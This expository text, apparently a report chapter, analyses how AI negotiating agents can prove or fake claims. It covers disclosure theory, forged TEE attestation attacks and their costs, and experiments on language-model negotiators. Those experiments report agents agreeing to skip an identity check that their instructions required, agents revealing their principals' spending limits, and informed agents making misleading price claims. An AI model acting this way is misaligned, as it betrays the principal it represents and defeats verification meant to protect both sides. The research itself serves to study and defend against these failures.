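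Developers of language models have done this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranked models by users' votes. The site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions there before releasing Llama 4. To see how much luck could matter, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, but a company clearly gains by choosing the higher of two such scores. The paper recommended that the site make every score permanent and limit the number of private versions.

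The seller of the robot could commit in advance to a plan for how many tests to run and how to run them, and then show every result, so that the buyer would notice if one were missing. But the seller could seal twenty plans for one test each and reveal only the one that went well, or run its first nineteen tests through another company. The plan is convincing only if the seller can't test outside it, for example because a single laboratory has the equipment and logs every run.

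Dai and colleagues study a seller that runs one public test and may then run more in secret. The secret tests do no harm if everyone knows how many are possible. A seller that can run at most five more can run five useless ones and show all the results, which proves it isn't hiding any. A laboratory could achieve the same by giving each seller five single-use test tokens, since an unused token proves a test never took place. When the buyer doesn't know the limit, the seller can't prove it has stopped. If the buyer is uncertain enough and the seller could gain by showing more good results, the seller ends up worse off than if it could rule out secret tests. Dai and colleagues compare this to the drug industry. Companies have to register some trials before they begin, but they can run others after a drug's approval without registering them, and have sometimes concealed the results.

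Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, gives an example of the harm this suspicion can do. A professor wants a raise from a dean, who thinks there is a 1/5 chance that the professor's research is good. The dean will give a small raise if that estimate rises to 2/5 and a big one if it rises to 4/5. The professor values the small raise at 1 and the big one at 1.2.

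If the dean can see every test, the professor's best choice is a lenient test that all good research passes, along with 3/8 of bad research. The chance of passing is 1/5 + 4/5 × 3/8 = 1/2. A pass raises the dean's estimate of the chance that the research is good to exactly 2/5, so the professor gets a small raise half the time, which is worth 0.5 on average.

This no longer works if the professor can run tests in secret. After a pass, the professor would secretly run a second, perfect test and show the result only if it was good. The dean knows this, and would take a single pass as a sign that the second test had gone badly. The professor therefore does better with a strict test that only 1/16 of bad research passes. A pass then leads directly to the big raise, so the professor gains nothing from further tests. The chance of passing is now 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/16 = 1/4, and the professor's average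 gain falls to 0.3. (Lou's preliminary draft puts the chance of a big raise at 40 percent, but the test it describes gives 25 percent.) The dean benefits because the stricter test lets through much less bad research.

### Records with the beginning cut off

Sometimes a party can't pick individual results but can choose where its record starts. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, takes the case of new hedge funds, which trade with their own money before they approach outside investors. Investors don't know when this trial period began. Suppose a fund's weekly returns, from first to last, were

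low, low, high, high, low, high, high.

In Jiang's model, investors who take a record at face value care only about the number of high weeks minus the number of low ones. For the whole record this is 4 − 3 = 1. If the fund shows only the last five weeks, it is 4 − 1 = 3.

Investors expect such cuts and discount what they see, but they can't tell exactly what was cut, since a good short record may be complete. Jiang finds that managers sometimes gain by showing more bad weeks than they have to. If the returns were high, low, high, the last week alone and all three weeks both give a difference of 1 between the number of high and low weeks. The manager shows all three, because a fund with only one week of history couldn't do so. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) considers senders with more freedom, who can leave out any part of a large dataset when the receiver doesn't know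 how much data there was.

Lou considers the opposite cut, where a company reports its results up to a certain date and hides later ones. The other side can prevent this by asking for a record that runs to the present day. To prevent cuts at the beginning, the fund could register its first week before it starts trading and include in each week's record a hash of the previous week's. Dropping the early weeks would then break the chain. But a manager could still start twenty funds, keep an unbroken chain for each, and show investors only the best performer.

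## Forgeable attestation and models in which lying has a price

Registers, single-use tokens, test logs and attestation all depend on signatures that only the right party can make. In attestation, a processor signs a report of which program it is running. In autumn 2025, researchers showed that anyone with physical access to certain common servers can forge these reports with equipment that costs less than $1,000. How far another agent can trust a report from such a server now depends on what a forgery would cost and what the forger would gain.

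### Three attacks and their prices

Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that they recovered a key that Intel's server processors use for attestation. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but theirs cost under $1,000. With the key, they could use any computer to sign a report about any program, and the report passed Intel's checks with the highest status, "UpToDate". A seller with such a key could record everything the buyer's agent tells it in a negotiation, while presenting a report for a program that deletes it all.

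WireTap, a related attack on an older generation of Intel servers, had come out a few weeks earlier. Its discoverers used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain meant to keep users' data private, and received a secret that only trusted machines should get. Chuang and colleagues also took a genuine attestation of an Nvidia graphics chip in one computer and passed it off as coming from another. Someone chatting with a language model on the second computer would have believed the hardware was protecting the conversation.

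Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope. They designed their TEEs for data centers, where the operator guards the machines. Neither plans a fix, and Intel says that it can't repair the memory encryption with a software update, so the chips now in use will stay vulnerable. Chuang and colleagues attribute the weakness to a trade-off between the strength of the encryption and the amount of memory it can protect. An earlier design for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version protects up to a terabyte.

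The vendors' position is reasonable for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company. It does little to reassure a buyer whose opponent runs the negotiating program on its own server, because that opponent possesses the machine and has a reason to cheat.

The third attack needs no physical access. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, studied EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with the company's current type of TEE. AMD's attestation reports include the chip's firmware version, and the chip signs with a different key for each version, so a machine with old, flawed firmware shouldn't be able to pass as an updated one. Shen and Qin recovered the secret from which the chip derives all these keys, so they can forge a valid report for any version. The attacker needs full control of the machine's software, which TEEs are supposed to withstand. Shen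 and Qin reported the two parts of the attack to AMD in January and April 2026, and AMD published a notice about the first.

| Attack | Made public | Servers whose reports it can forge | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Older Intel | Physical access, under $1,000 of equipment, under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Newer Intel | Physical access, under $1,000 of equipment, about 15 minutes |
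| Shen and Qin's | May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | Control of the machine's software |

The times in the table come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by someone who works at Ritual, a company that builds on TEEs. A buyer's agent can protect itself from the third attack by refusing reports from Milan chips. Protecting itself from the first two the same way would mean refusing most Intel servers that offer TEEs.

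### Proving who has the machine

Since the cheap attacks require access to the machine, one response is to prove who has it. Intel has introduced Platform Ownership Endorsements for its own chips, and Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes a version that also covers AMD and Arm. Both work in much the same way:

1. An organization, such as a cloud company, collects the unique number of every chip in its data centers and signs each one.
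2. The buyer's agent checks an attestation report as usual.
3. It then compares the chip number that comes with the report with the numbers the organization has signed.

This check works even against someone with a stolen key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from. If the seller extracts a key from a server in its own workshop, its forged reports will carry a chip number that no cloud company has signed. A cloud company can also withdraw its signature when it sells a machine. In Sakurai's tests on Intel chips, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

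The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead sends people to confirm where a machine is and records the result in a shared register. This helps when the operator can't or won't sign anything, but someone has to visit every machine.

Each of these schemes brings back trust in an operator, which TEEs were supposed to make unnecessary. The forum post concedes that "using endorsements means trusting the endorser". One reader asked whether the advice meant trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The poster answered that the 2025 attacks require physical access to the machine and that guarded data centers prevent such access, though a government could still force a provider to cooperate. Sakurai likewise accepts that the proof depends on how well the organization guards its buildings.

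For most bargains this is still a good exchange, for the same reason that a bank's record is better than the buyer's word. A cloud company usually doesn't care who gets the better price for a used robot, and a scandal would cost it far more than a bribe would bring in. Imamura recommends running audit programs on the machines of a neutral third party that has no reason to cheat either side. But the cloud company isn't neutral when an AI agent is buying computing time from it, because the host is then also the seller. Guards also don't stop an employee who controls the server's software remotely, which may be enough for an attack like Shen and Qin's.

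Using several operators makes a false result easier to detect but increases the risk of a leak. If three cloud companies run the same pricing program on the same inputs, a false result from one of them will differ from the other two. But all three then hold the buyer's valuation, and any of them could leak it. Splitting the valuation into shares, as the Danish sugar-beet auction did with its bids, avoids this but makes the computation slower.

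### From impossible to expensive

Disclosure theory has a simple way to describe forgeable evidence. Kartik and Tercieux (2011), in *Implementation with Evidence*, give every piece of evidence a cost that depends on the facts. Let c(e, t) be what it costs a party of type t to present evidence e. Hard evidence is the special case in which

c(e, t) = 0 if e is in E(t), and c(e, t) is prohibitively high otherwise.

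Cheap talk is the opposite of hard evidence, since every type can send every message for free. An attestation report from an Intel server to which someone has physical access falls between the two.

What the evidence proves then depends on the stakes. If presenting e can gain a party at most G, the other side can safely conclude only that the party's type is in

{t : c(e, t) ≤ G}.

If forging a report costs $1,000, the report can therefore be conclusive in a deal where lying gains $500 but almost worthless in one where lying gains $8,000.

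### Claims that everyone inflates

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, models communication in which lying is possible but costly. The cost may come from fines after random audits, the work of falsifying accounts, or a dislike of lying. It rises with the size of the lie, at an increasing rate. Staging an invoice is somewhat similar, since a larger false invoice requires moving more money through the supplier and gives more people a reason to ask questions.

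In a simplified version of Kartik's main example, a robot's quality t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the seller knows it. The seller claims a quality x, also between 0 and 1. Overstating the quality by d costs the seller kd², where k = 2. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality it expects.

Honesty can't be an equilibrium. If the buyer believed every claim, a very small lie would cost almost nothing and still raise the price, so every seller would exaggerate a little. The buyer would discount the claims, and an honest seller would then look worse than it is. Exaggeration stops growing when no seller gains by passing for a slightly better one. Doing so would raise the price by one unit for each unit of quality. It would also require a higher claim, and each extra unit of claim costs 4(x − t). If x′ is the rate at which claims rise with quality, the two balance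 when

4(x − t) × x′ = 1.

With x = 0 for the worst seller, the solution is

e^(−4x) = 1 − 4(x − t).

The overstatement x − t starts at 0 and approaches 1/4 as quality rises.

| True quality | Claim | Price | Cost of the lie | What the seller keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
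| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |

The buyer knows how much the sellers in the first three rows exaggerate, so it can work out their true quality. Lying lowers these sellers' payoffs and gains them nothing, but any one of them would do even worse if it stopped, because the buyer would underestimate its quality. For example, the buyer would mistake a truthful seller with quality 0.4 for one with quality 0.2.

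Sellers with quality above about 0.6 can't exaggerate as much as they would like, because the highest possible claim is 1. They all claim 1, and the buyer pays the group's average quality, 0.80. Kartik proves that some of the highest-quality sellers are always in such a group when there is a highest possible claim and telling the truth carries the smallest penalty.

If k is 1/2 or less in this example, every seller claims 1 and the buyer learns nothing, as with cheap talk. As k grows, claims move closer to the truth and the group at the top shrinks. Kartik also considers sellers that can stay silent or make vague claims without penalty. In the equilibria Kartik constructs, the buyer takes silence to mean the lowest quality and a vague claim to mean the lowest quality in its range, so neither helps the seller. With a very large k, the model therefore gives nearly the same result as Grossman's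 and Milgrom's unraveling.

### A forgery that can prove anything

Forged attestation differs from lying in Kartik's model because its cost doesn't grow with the size of the lie. Someone who has extracted a key can sign a wild claim as easily as a modest one. One of the forged reports that passed Intel's checks contained measurements that made no sense.

Suppose a program in a TEE tests each robot and reports its value, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. An honest report is free, and forging a report costs F, whatever the reported value. In equilibrium, the highest price any seller can get is P.

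- Sellers with robots worth less than P − F forge a report of a value above P.
- Sellers with robots worth between P − F and P show an honest report, and the buyer believes it.
- Sellers with robots worth more than P also show an honest report, but the buyer pays only P, because some of the reports like theirs are forgeries.

P has to equal the average value of the robots behind these high reports. So the amount by which the good robots exceed P, added up over all of them, has to match the amount by which the forgers' robots fall short. In units of $100,000, this means

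(1 − P)² = P² − F², and therefore P = (1 + F²)/2.

The share of sellers who forge is P − F, or (1 − F)²/2.

| Cost of forging a report | Highest price | Sellers who forge |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50,005 | 49% |
| $20,000 | $52,000 | 32% |
| $50,000 | $62,500 | 12.5% |
| $100,000 or more | $100,000 | None |

When forging costs $1,000, attestation is nearly useless here, because the highest price is only $5 more than a buyer would pay for a random robot with no report. Even a forging cost of $20,000 barely helps the owners of the best robots. At the earlier estimate of $170,000, nobody would forge.

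### When forging pays

The F in this table is the cost per deal, which may be much less than the price of the equipment. Suppose a forger spends K once and uses the stolen key in N deals. In each deal there is a probability q that someone catches it, and it then pays a penalty of L. If each deal gains it g, forging pays when Ng is more than K + NqL, or

g > K/N + qL.

With K = $1,000 and N = 500, the fixed part K/N is $2. With K = $170,000, it would have been $340. These figures exclude the forger's skill and the server itself, but a firm that runs its own agents may already own a suitable server. Several firms could also share one key.

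If getting caught ends the scheme, then with q at 1 percent the forger can expect to complete about 99 deals instead of 500, which raises the fixed part to about $10. That is still far too little to deter anyone, so nearly all the deterrence has to come from qL.

In the earlier example of the used robot, a buyer that values it at $60,000 saves $8,000 if the seller's device accepts a forged report that puts the valuation at $44,000. Deterring the forgery takes a penalty of about $800,000 if the chance of getting caught is 1 percent, but only about $40,000 if the chance is 20 percent. A buyer could conceivably post a deposit of $40,000 for a robot at that price, but not one of $800,000.

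Raising q is difficult because a forged report passes the same checks as a genuine one. The seller would have to learn of the fraud some other way, such as from a later audit of the buyer's books or from a former employee. Anonymous parties are also harder to penalize because they can abandon their names and reputations, so the deposit has to cover nearly all of L.

Custody endorsements work mainly by raising K. A forger that needs a key from a guarded data center has to get equipment past the guards, install it on a working server and retrieve the results, probably with help from several insiders who might report it. This costs far more than $1,000, though nobody has published a reliable figure. A forger with billions at stake may still find it worthwhile, but one trying to save money on a robot is unlikely to.

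### Evidence that depends on chance

The detection probability q also makes evidence random, which the usual theory leaves out. *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2026) lets a party choose among sources of evidence without knowing exactly what each will produce. Ordinary hard evidence is the special case in which the party knows the result in advance.

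The running example is an employee who names someone as a reference. The employee knows how productive they are but can't be sure what the reference will say. A reference may be too generous or too harsh in a particular case, but can't overstate the employee's productivity on average. An employee whose productivity is 40 could therefore choose a reference who says 80 half the time and 0 otherwise. An employer who hears 80 can't rule out that the employee's productivity is only 40.

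The terms on offer determine whether the employee gains from such a gamble. If the employer hires anyone with a reference of at least 80, the employee worth 40 has an even chance of getting the job. If the employer instead pays each employee the figure in the reference, the gamble gains the employee nothing on average. Two agents trading a robot could apply the same idea to an imperfect inspection. The seller has less reason to pick an erratic inspector if the price rises gradually with the inspection score than if one good score is enough to secure the sale.

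Ben-Porath and colleagues also look for cases in which the receiver can ask for the same item regardless of what the parties want. They find a condition under which every set of evidence a party might end up with contains one best item to show. Normality is a similar condition for evidence that doesn't depend on chance.

Forged attestation fits this framework too. If honest reports always pass and forged ones pass with probability 1 − q, a report that passes raises the odds that the sender is honest by a factor of

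1/(1 − q).

With q at 1 percent, the odds rise by only about 1 percent. A seller that thought honesty and forgery equally likely should still think them about equally likely. The small chance of detection can deter forgery if the penalty is large enough, but it hardly helps the seller recognize a forged report.

### How valuable a secret can the hardware protect?

A similar calculation limits the scheme in which an inventor's agent shows an idea to an investor's agent inside a TEE. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the idea among TEEs run by different providers, so that any k of them could reconstruct it but fewer than k could not. They then ask when k providers would gain by stealing it.

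Let ω be the value of the idea, of which each of the k thieves gets an equal share. Let p be the probability that a given provider's breach comes to light, independently of the others, and C the penalty for each provider if the theft comes out. Nobody notices anything with probability (1 − p)^k, so theft doesn't pay if

(1 − p)^k × ω/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)^k) × C.

Solving this for ω gives the highest value that the scheme can protect, which is the bound Stephenson and colleagues state:

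Φ = k(1 − (1 − p)^k)C/(1 − p)^k.

The inequality just before this bound in the paper doesn't match it. The inequality uses p^k as the probability of detection, which would mean that a theft is detected only if every breach is detected. If p is 10 percent and k is 3, the maximum value of an idea that can be protected is 0.003C under that inequality, but about 1.1C under the stated bound. The appendix starts from the correct version.

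The appendix also works through an example with five providers, any three of which could recover the idea. Stephenson and colleagues set p at 0.5 percent and assume that larger conspiracies are especially likely to be exposed. They set C at $7.5 billion, their rough estimate of the value of a provider's whole TEE business. The scheme can then protect an idea worth about $1 billion. Without the extra assumption about conspiracies, the formula above gives about $340 million.

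When p is small, Φ is roughly k²pC, so it approaches 0 as p does. If p were one in a million in the same example, the limit would be about $67,500. In the model, an inventor with a more valuable idea shows only the part that the scheme can protect, so as p approaches 0, the inventor is back to showing nothing.

Stephenson and colleagues wrote this in February 2025, before WireTap and TEE.fail, and expected an attempted breach to leave traces, for example in the platform's logs. But after an attack like TEE.fail, Intel's checks still give the machine the highest status, so detection depends mostly on guards and cameras. The paper mentions proof of cloud as a useful addition. An investor who hosts the TEE in its own office faces no independent guards, so the inventor should insist on another host, regardless of the attestation report.

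### Mathematics can age too

Cryptographic proofs depend on certain problems being hard to solve, not on who has the machine. Mathematicians can't prove that these problems are hard. They believe it because years of attempts to solve them have failed, but AI systems have begun to make new attempts much faster.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers and a candidate for an American standard. According to CyberScoop, the attack halves HAWK's effective key strength, so keys would have to be twice as long to give the same security. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving 128 bits to 64 reduces that work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities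 in cryptographic algorithms* puts the cost of finding the attack at roughly $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. No working system used it yet, so nobody had relied on a signature that someone could now forge.

The same model also found a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher in which both sides share one key. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and the weakened version has fewer of them. The Decoder reports about the same cost for this attack. According to Anthropic, it doesn't affect any system now in use either.

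A weakness in a signature algorithm can do more damage than a stolen chip key. A stolen key lets a forger produce reports from one chip, which a custody list can exclude. If a signature algorithm fails completely, a forger can sign as any bank, auditor or licensing office that uses it, and can also sign a false custody list. In the forging test, the cost K of finding the weakness is spread over every forged signature, and once someone publishes the method, other forgers pay only for the computing.

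How long a cryptographic scheme must stay secure depends on what it protects. A seller needs the signature on a buyer's certificate of funds to be secure only until the money arrives. Encryption must last as long as the secret matters, because the other side can store the messages from a secret computation and decrypt them years later. A firm that buys one robot may not care if its valuation is revealed in 2035, but a firm that buys the same component every year might.

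The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks these discoveries are well timed because the world is already replacing its older public-key algorithms, and AI can test the replacements before everyone depends on them. He makes an exception for a future in which AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers use.

Agents can prepare for a signature algorithm being broken by requiring two signatures on important records, made with algorithms that depend on unrelated mathematical problems, so that a forger would have to break both. To check an older record, agents can see whether its hash was in a public log before anyone knew of the weakness. Someone who breaks the auditor's signature algorithm in 2027 can sign a false cost report and date it 2025, but can't insert it into the 2025 entries of a log if others have kept the log's root from that year and the hash function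 is still secure.

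## Do AI negotiators act on proof? Experiments with language models

A sound proof is useful only if the agent that receives it draws the right conclusion. Disclosure theory assumes that buyers understand exactly what a proof shows and treat a seller's silence with suspicion. Most AI negotiators are language models, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that these models do neither reliably.

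### Signatures as text

A language model works only on the text in its context. It may manage toy arithmetic modulo 23, but to check a real signature it has to call ordinary software and read the result. That result is also text, such as "verified: true", and a dishonest host could write the same text. The model also can't detect whether it is running in a TEE, because its computation is identical on any machine.

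Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, gave agents real signed credentials and tools to sign and check them. The models, all from OpenAI, had to pass the credentials around and carry out the steps in order. GPT-4.1 completed two of the three procedures nearly every time but had a low success rate on the third. In several cases, models dropped or misspelled fields while copying a credential, which invalidated the signature. In one run, an agent failed to prove its identity, and the two agents agreed that checking only one side was enough, although their instructions required checking both. Skipping a check is more serious than a copying error, which would only have prevented a deal, because it could let an impostor in.

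### Ten models and a secret invention

The inventor–investor scheme depends on the inventor's agent sharing the idea once it has evidence that a TEE protects it. Bottazzi and Park tested whether the agent does so. They had earlier found that language models playing the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under TEE protection.

Ten models each represented the inventors of ten inventions. Their instructions explained the scheme and asked them to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of a leak. A buyer's agent then asked for the full technical details. The evidence about the environment came in four versions:

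1. The instructions said that there was no TEE and that messages might leak.
2. The instructions said that the agent was in a TEE.
3. They said the same, and the agent had to call a checking tool before it replied. The tool reported a valid attestation.
4. As in the third version, but the tool reported that attestation had failed.

Five runs of each combination made 2,000 runs in total. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (every detail disclosed).

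| Model | No TEE | TEE claimed | Attestation passes | Attestation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
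| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the scores would be 0 without a TEE and 1 with a secure one. None of the ten language models came close to this pattern. GPT-4o disclosed most of the invention after learning that its messages might leak, and Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed only a quarter after a valid attestation.

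Compared with the bare claim of a TEE, a failed attestation made every model disclose less, and even less than when there was no TEE. This is sensible, since an agent that was promised protection and finds it missing may suspect a trick. A valid attestation raised average disclosure by only 0.02, although seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less. Without GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average gain would have been about 0.15.

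Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can detect danger but can't reliably verify safety. This may be too harsh, because in the third version, unlike the second, the attestation passes and the model also has to call a tool. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed nothing in at least half of their runs with a valid attestation, and the tool call itself may have disrupted their replies. The third and fourth versions differ only in the tool's result, and all ten models responded to it in the right direction, disclosing more when attestation passed, though by very different amounts. Some caution about a valid report is also reasonable after the forged attestations of 2025.

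The researchers made up the tool's answers instead of using a real TEE. They couldn't have scored the replies in a real one, because the scheme keeps the conversation secret. The substitution matters less than it would with people, since the model would see the same text either way. But a model may recognize that it is being tested. In *Trilemma* (2026), an experiment on how agents keep secrets, about a quarter of the agents treated their situation as constructed for them.

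### A genuine signature on a false claim

A negotiator also has to know the limits of what a valid signature proves. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) had agents choose between two software packages. In describing the weaker package, its publisher had included one false sentence about the rival. In the basic version, the agent picked the weaker package in all 72 cases. With a valid signature from the publisher attached, it still did so in 69, and in 36 of its replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature proved only who had published the package, just as the supplier's signature on the staged invoice proved only who had issued it.

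Labelling the description as the publisher's own statement didn't help, because the agent repeated the label and still relied on the claim. But models differ widely. When the agents had to install a package rather than name one, GPT-5.5 never acted on the unsigned claim, while Claude Opus 5 did in 60 percent of cases.

Even when a fact is verified, a buyer may have to work out what it implies about the other side's incentives. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated a market for services such as repairs, with GPT-5.1 playing both experts and customers. A customer has a big or a small problem, and only the expert can tell which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. In one version, customers could verify which treatment they got, so the expert had to charge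 the price for that treatment.

An expert who charges 3 for the cheaper treatment and 7 for the expensive one earns 1 either way and has no reason to cheat. If the expert charges 9 for the expensive treatment instead, it earns 3 and the expert will recommend it to everyone. A customer who understands this compares the markups, but the model customers mostly looked at how low the prices were. Over 16 rounds, markets with verifiable treatment did no better than markets without any rules.

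### How models read silence

Unraveling requires the same kind of reasoning, because the buyer has to ask why a seller showed nothing. People often don't ask this. In the laboratory experiments of *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, receivers were not sceptical enough about information that senders withheld, so senders didn't always disclose it.

Large language models are fairly good at weighing evidence they are given. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models the evidence from historical London criminal trials in three stages and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. The larger models' answers roughly followed the rules of probability, while the smaller models' were noisier. But the models were always given all the evidence by the end, so they had no reason to account for anything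 the prosecution might be hiding.

Models have more trouble judging what a missing entry proves. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, wrote 2,500 pairs of questions about whether something was absent from a record. Both questions in a pair listed the same facts, but one record was complete and the other was partial or covered too narrow a subject. A missing entry justifies the answer "no" only when the record is complete. Models from three families often answered "no" for the other records too, especially when the text only implied that the record was partial. Changing the prompt mostly replaced this error with the opposite one, refusing to answer "no" even when the record was complete. A buyer's agent that makes the first error might look at the loans a seller chose to show, find none secured on the robot, and conclude that no such loan exists.

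Extreme scepticism can also be a mistake when the sender is a language model. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), model buyers had a private type, low or high, that they couldn't prove. On average, low-type buyers truthfully revealed their type in 52 percent of their messages and posed as high in 1.4 percent. High-type buyers revealed theirs in 48 percent and posed as low in 4 percent. The remaining messages, which revealed no type, were about equally common for both, so a seller could learn almost nothing from them about which type a buyer was.

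None of these experiments tests unraveling directly. A simple test could use the machine worth 20, 40, 60 or 80, with one model deciding whether to prove the value and another deciding what to pay. A buyer that pays 50, the average of the four values, for a machine without proof is ignoring the seller's silence. One that pays 20 is inferring that the machine has the lowest value, as Grossman and Milgrom assumed buyers would. The best price would be the average value of the machines whose sellers stay silent, and that average depends on which model is selling.

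### Deals that break the principal's instructions

An agent can also make a zero-knowledge proof useless by revealing what the proof hides, for example by mentioning its $70,000 spending limit in a message.

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how often this happens. The paper introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 consumer negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and used goods. It turns five duties from American agency law into checks that a program can run on the log:

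- **Loyalty:** the agent never accepts terms worse than the principal's limit.
- **Authority:** it asks first when its instructions require approval.
- **Confidentiality:** it doesn't reveal the limit, sensitive facts or weaknesses such as a deadline.
- **Candor:** it doesn't misstate offers to the principal.
- **Diligence:** it appeals to a higher level when an institution refuses to move.

A negotiation counts as a faithful success if it has the right outcome and no breach of the first three duties.

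The counterparty is a fixed program that uses templates for its messages. It concedes when the agent shows relevant evidence, such as a receipt. If the agent reveals its limit, the counterparty offers exactly that and stays there. This makes it possible to measure the effect of a single sentence. A simple rule-based agent captured 70 percent of the gains available to a faithful agent. When Liu added one sentence revealing the agent's limit, it captured none.

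Liu tested 17 models with openly available weights on 1,435 of the negotiations. Their rates of faithful success ranged from 6 to 75 percent, compared with 92 percent for the rule-based agent. They revealed the principal's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations, and 16 of the 17 revealed it more often than they broke it. One agent asked an internet provider for a credit of $165, added that its client needed at least $145, and got $145.

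The models that closed more deals also tended to be more faithful. But in 48 percent of the 13,755 agreements, the agent breached at least one of the three duties, and even the most faithful model did so in 18 percent of its agreements. A signed agreement therefore doesn't show that the agent represented its principal properly. A seller can verify that an offer is within the agent's mandate, but the principal still has to check how the agent arrived at it.

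The loss from disclosure depends on the counterparty that Liu programmed. Language models are often much worse than that counterparty at exploiting what they know. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models bargain over groceries. When only the seller knew both reservation prices, in theory it should have taken most of the gains, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides it got just 29 percent. The informed agents made misleading claims about their own prices, but these didn't get them better deals. However, a firm that wants to exploit a leaked reservation price can use a few lines of code instead of a language model, so it is sensible for a principal to plan for Liu's harsher assumption.

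The benchmark's principals are fictional. Its checks look for particular strings and phrases, so they can miss an agent that hints at its limit in other words. Liu also left out the leading commercial models and turned off extended reasoning where possible. The percentages will soon be out of date, as will those for the inventor's agents. By November 2026, researchers were already testing GPT-6 models. The scenarios and checks will stay useful for longer because anyone can run them on a new model.

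### Code that verifies, models that bargain

These results suggest giving ordinary code the parts of the job that have a definite answer. When a proof arrives, a program can check the signature, the date and whether the issuer is on an approved list. It then gives the model a short statement, such as "A bank on your list confirmed today that the buyer has at least $180,000." The model never handles the credential, so it can't misspell a field or agree to skip a check. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues plan to have such code handle credentials and let the model decide when to share them and how to interpret their claims. In their tests, running the tools and looking up keys took less than 1 percent of the time, and the models took nearly all the rest.

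The code must also be able to stop a deal, because a model may ignore a warning. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool withheld its results when it had no passage that answered the question. Three models then declined to answer 84 percent of the time, up from 24 percent, but the rate for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4 to 3.2 percent. If a seller requires proof of funds, its software should not sign a contract without that proof, whatever the model writes.

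Liu tried a guard of this kind on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. It prevented nearly all unauthorized agreements but didn't stop the model from revealing its limit, and the rate of faithful success barely changed. One remedy is to keep the limit out of the model's context. The model could work towards a target price while a separate program holds the limit, blocks any offer above it and produces the zero-knowledge proof. The model's pattern of offers might still reveal something about the limit.

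For an inventor, the software could open the session only after attestation passes. The model could then be instructed to share the idea, without having to judge whether the hardware is safe.

Code can also make missing proof easier to notice. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models were poor at spotting what someone had removed from a document, but did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. A negotiating program could list every proof it asked for and write "not provided" beside the missing ones. If it has data on how often sellers lack an inspection report, it can also calculate a fair price for a robot offered without one, as in Dye's model.

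The model still has to decide which proofs to request, how far to trust an issuer with an interest in the deal, and what to offer, and reliable information doesn't guarantee that it will decide well. According to *Who Should Know What?* (2026), full disclosure in simulated trade lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains and raised GPT-6 Luna's. With full information, Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.1 made more balanced offers in bargaining but reached substantially less balanced deals.
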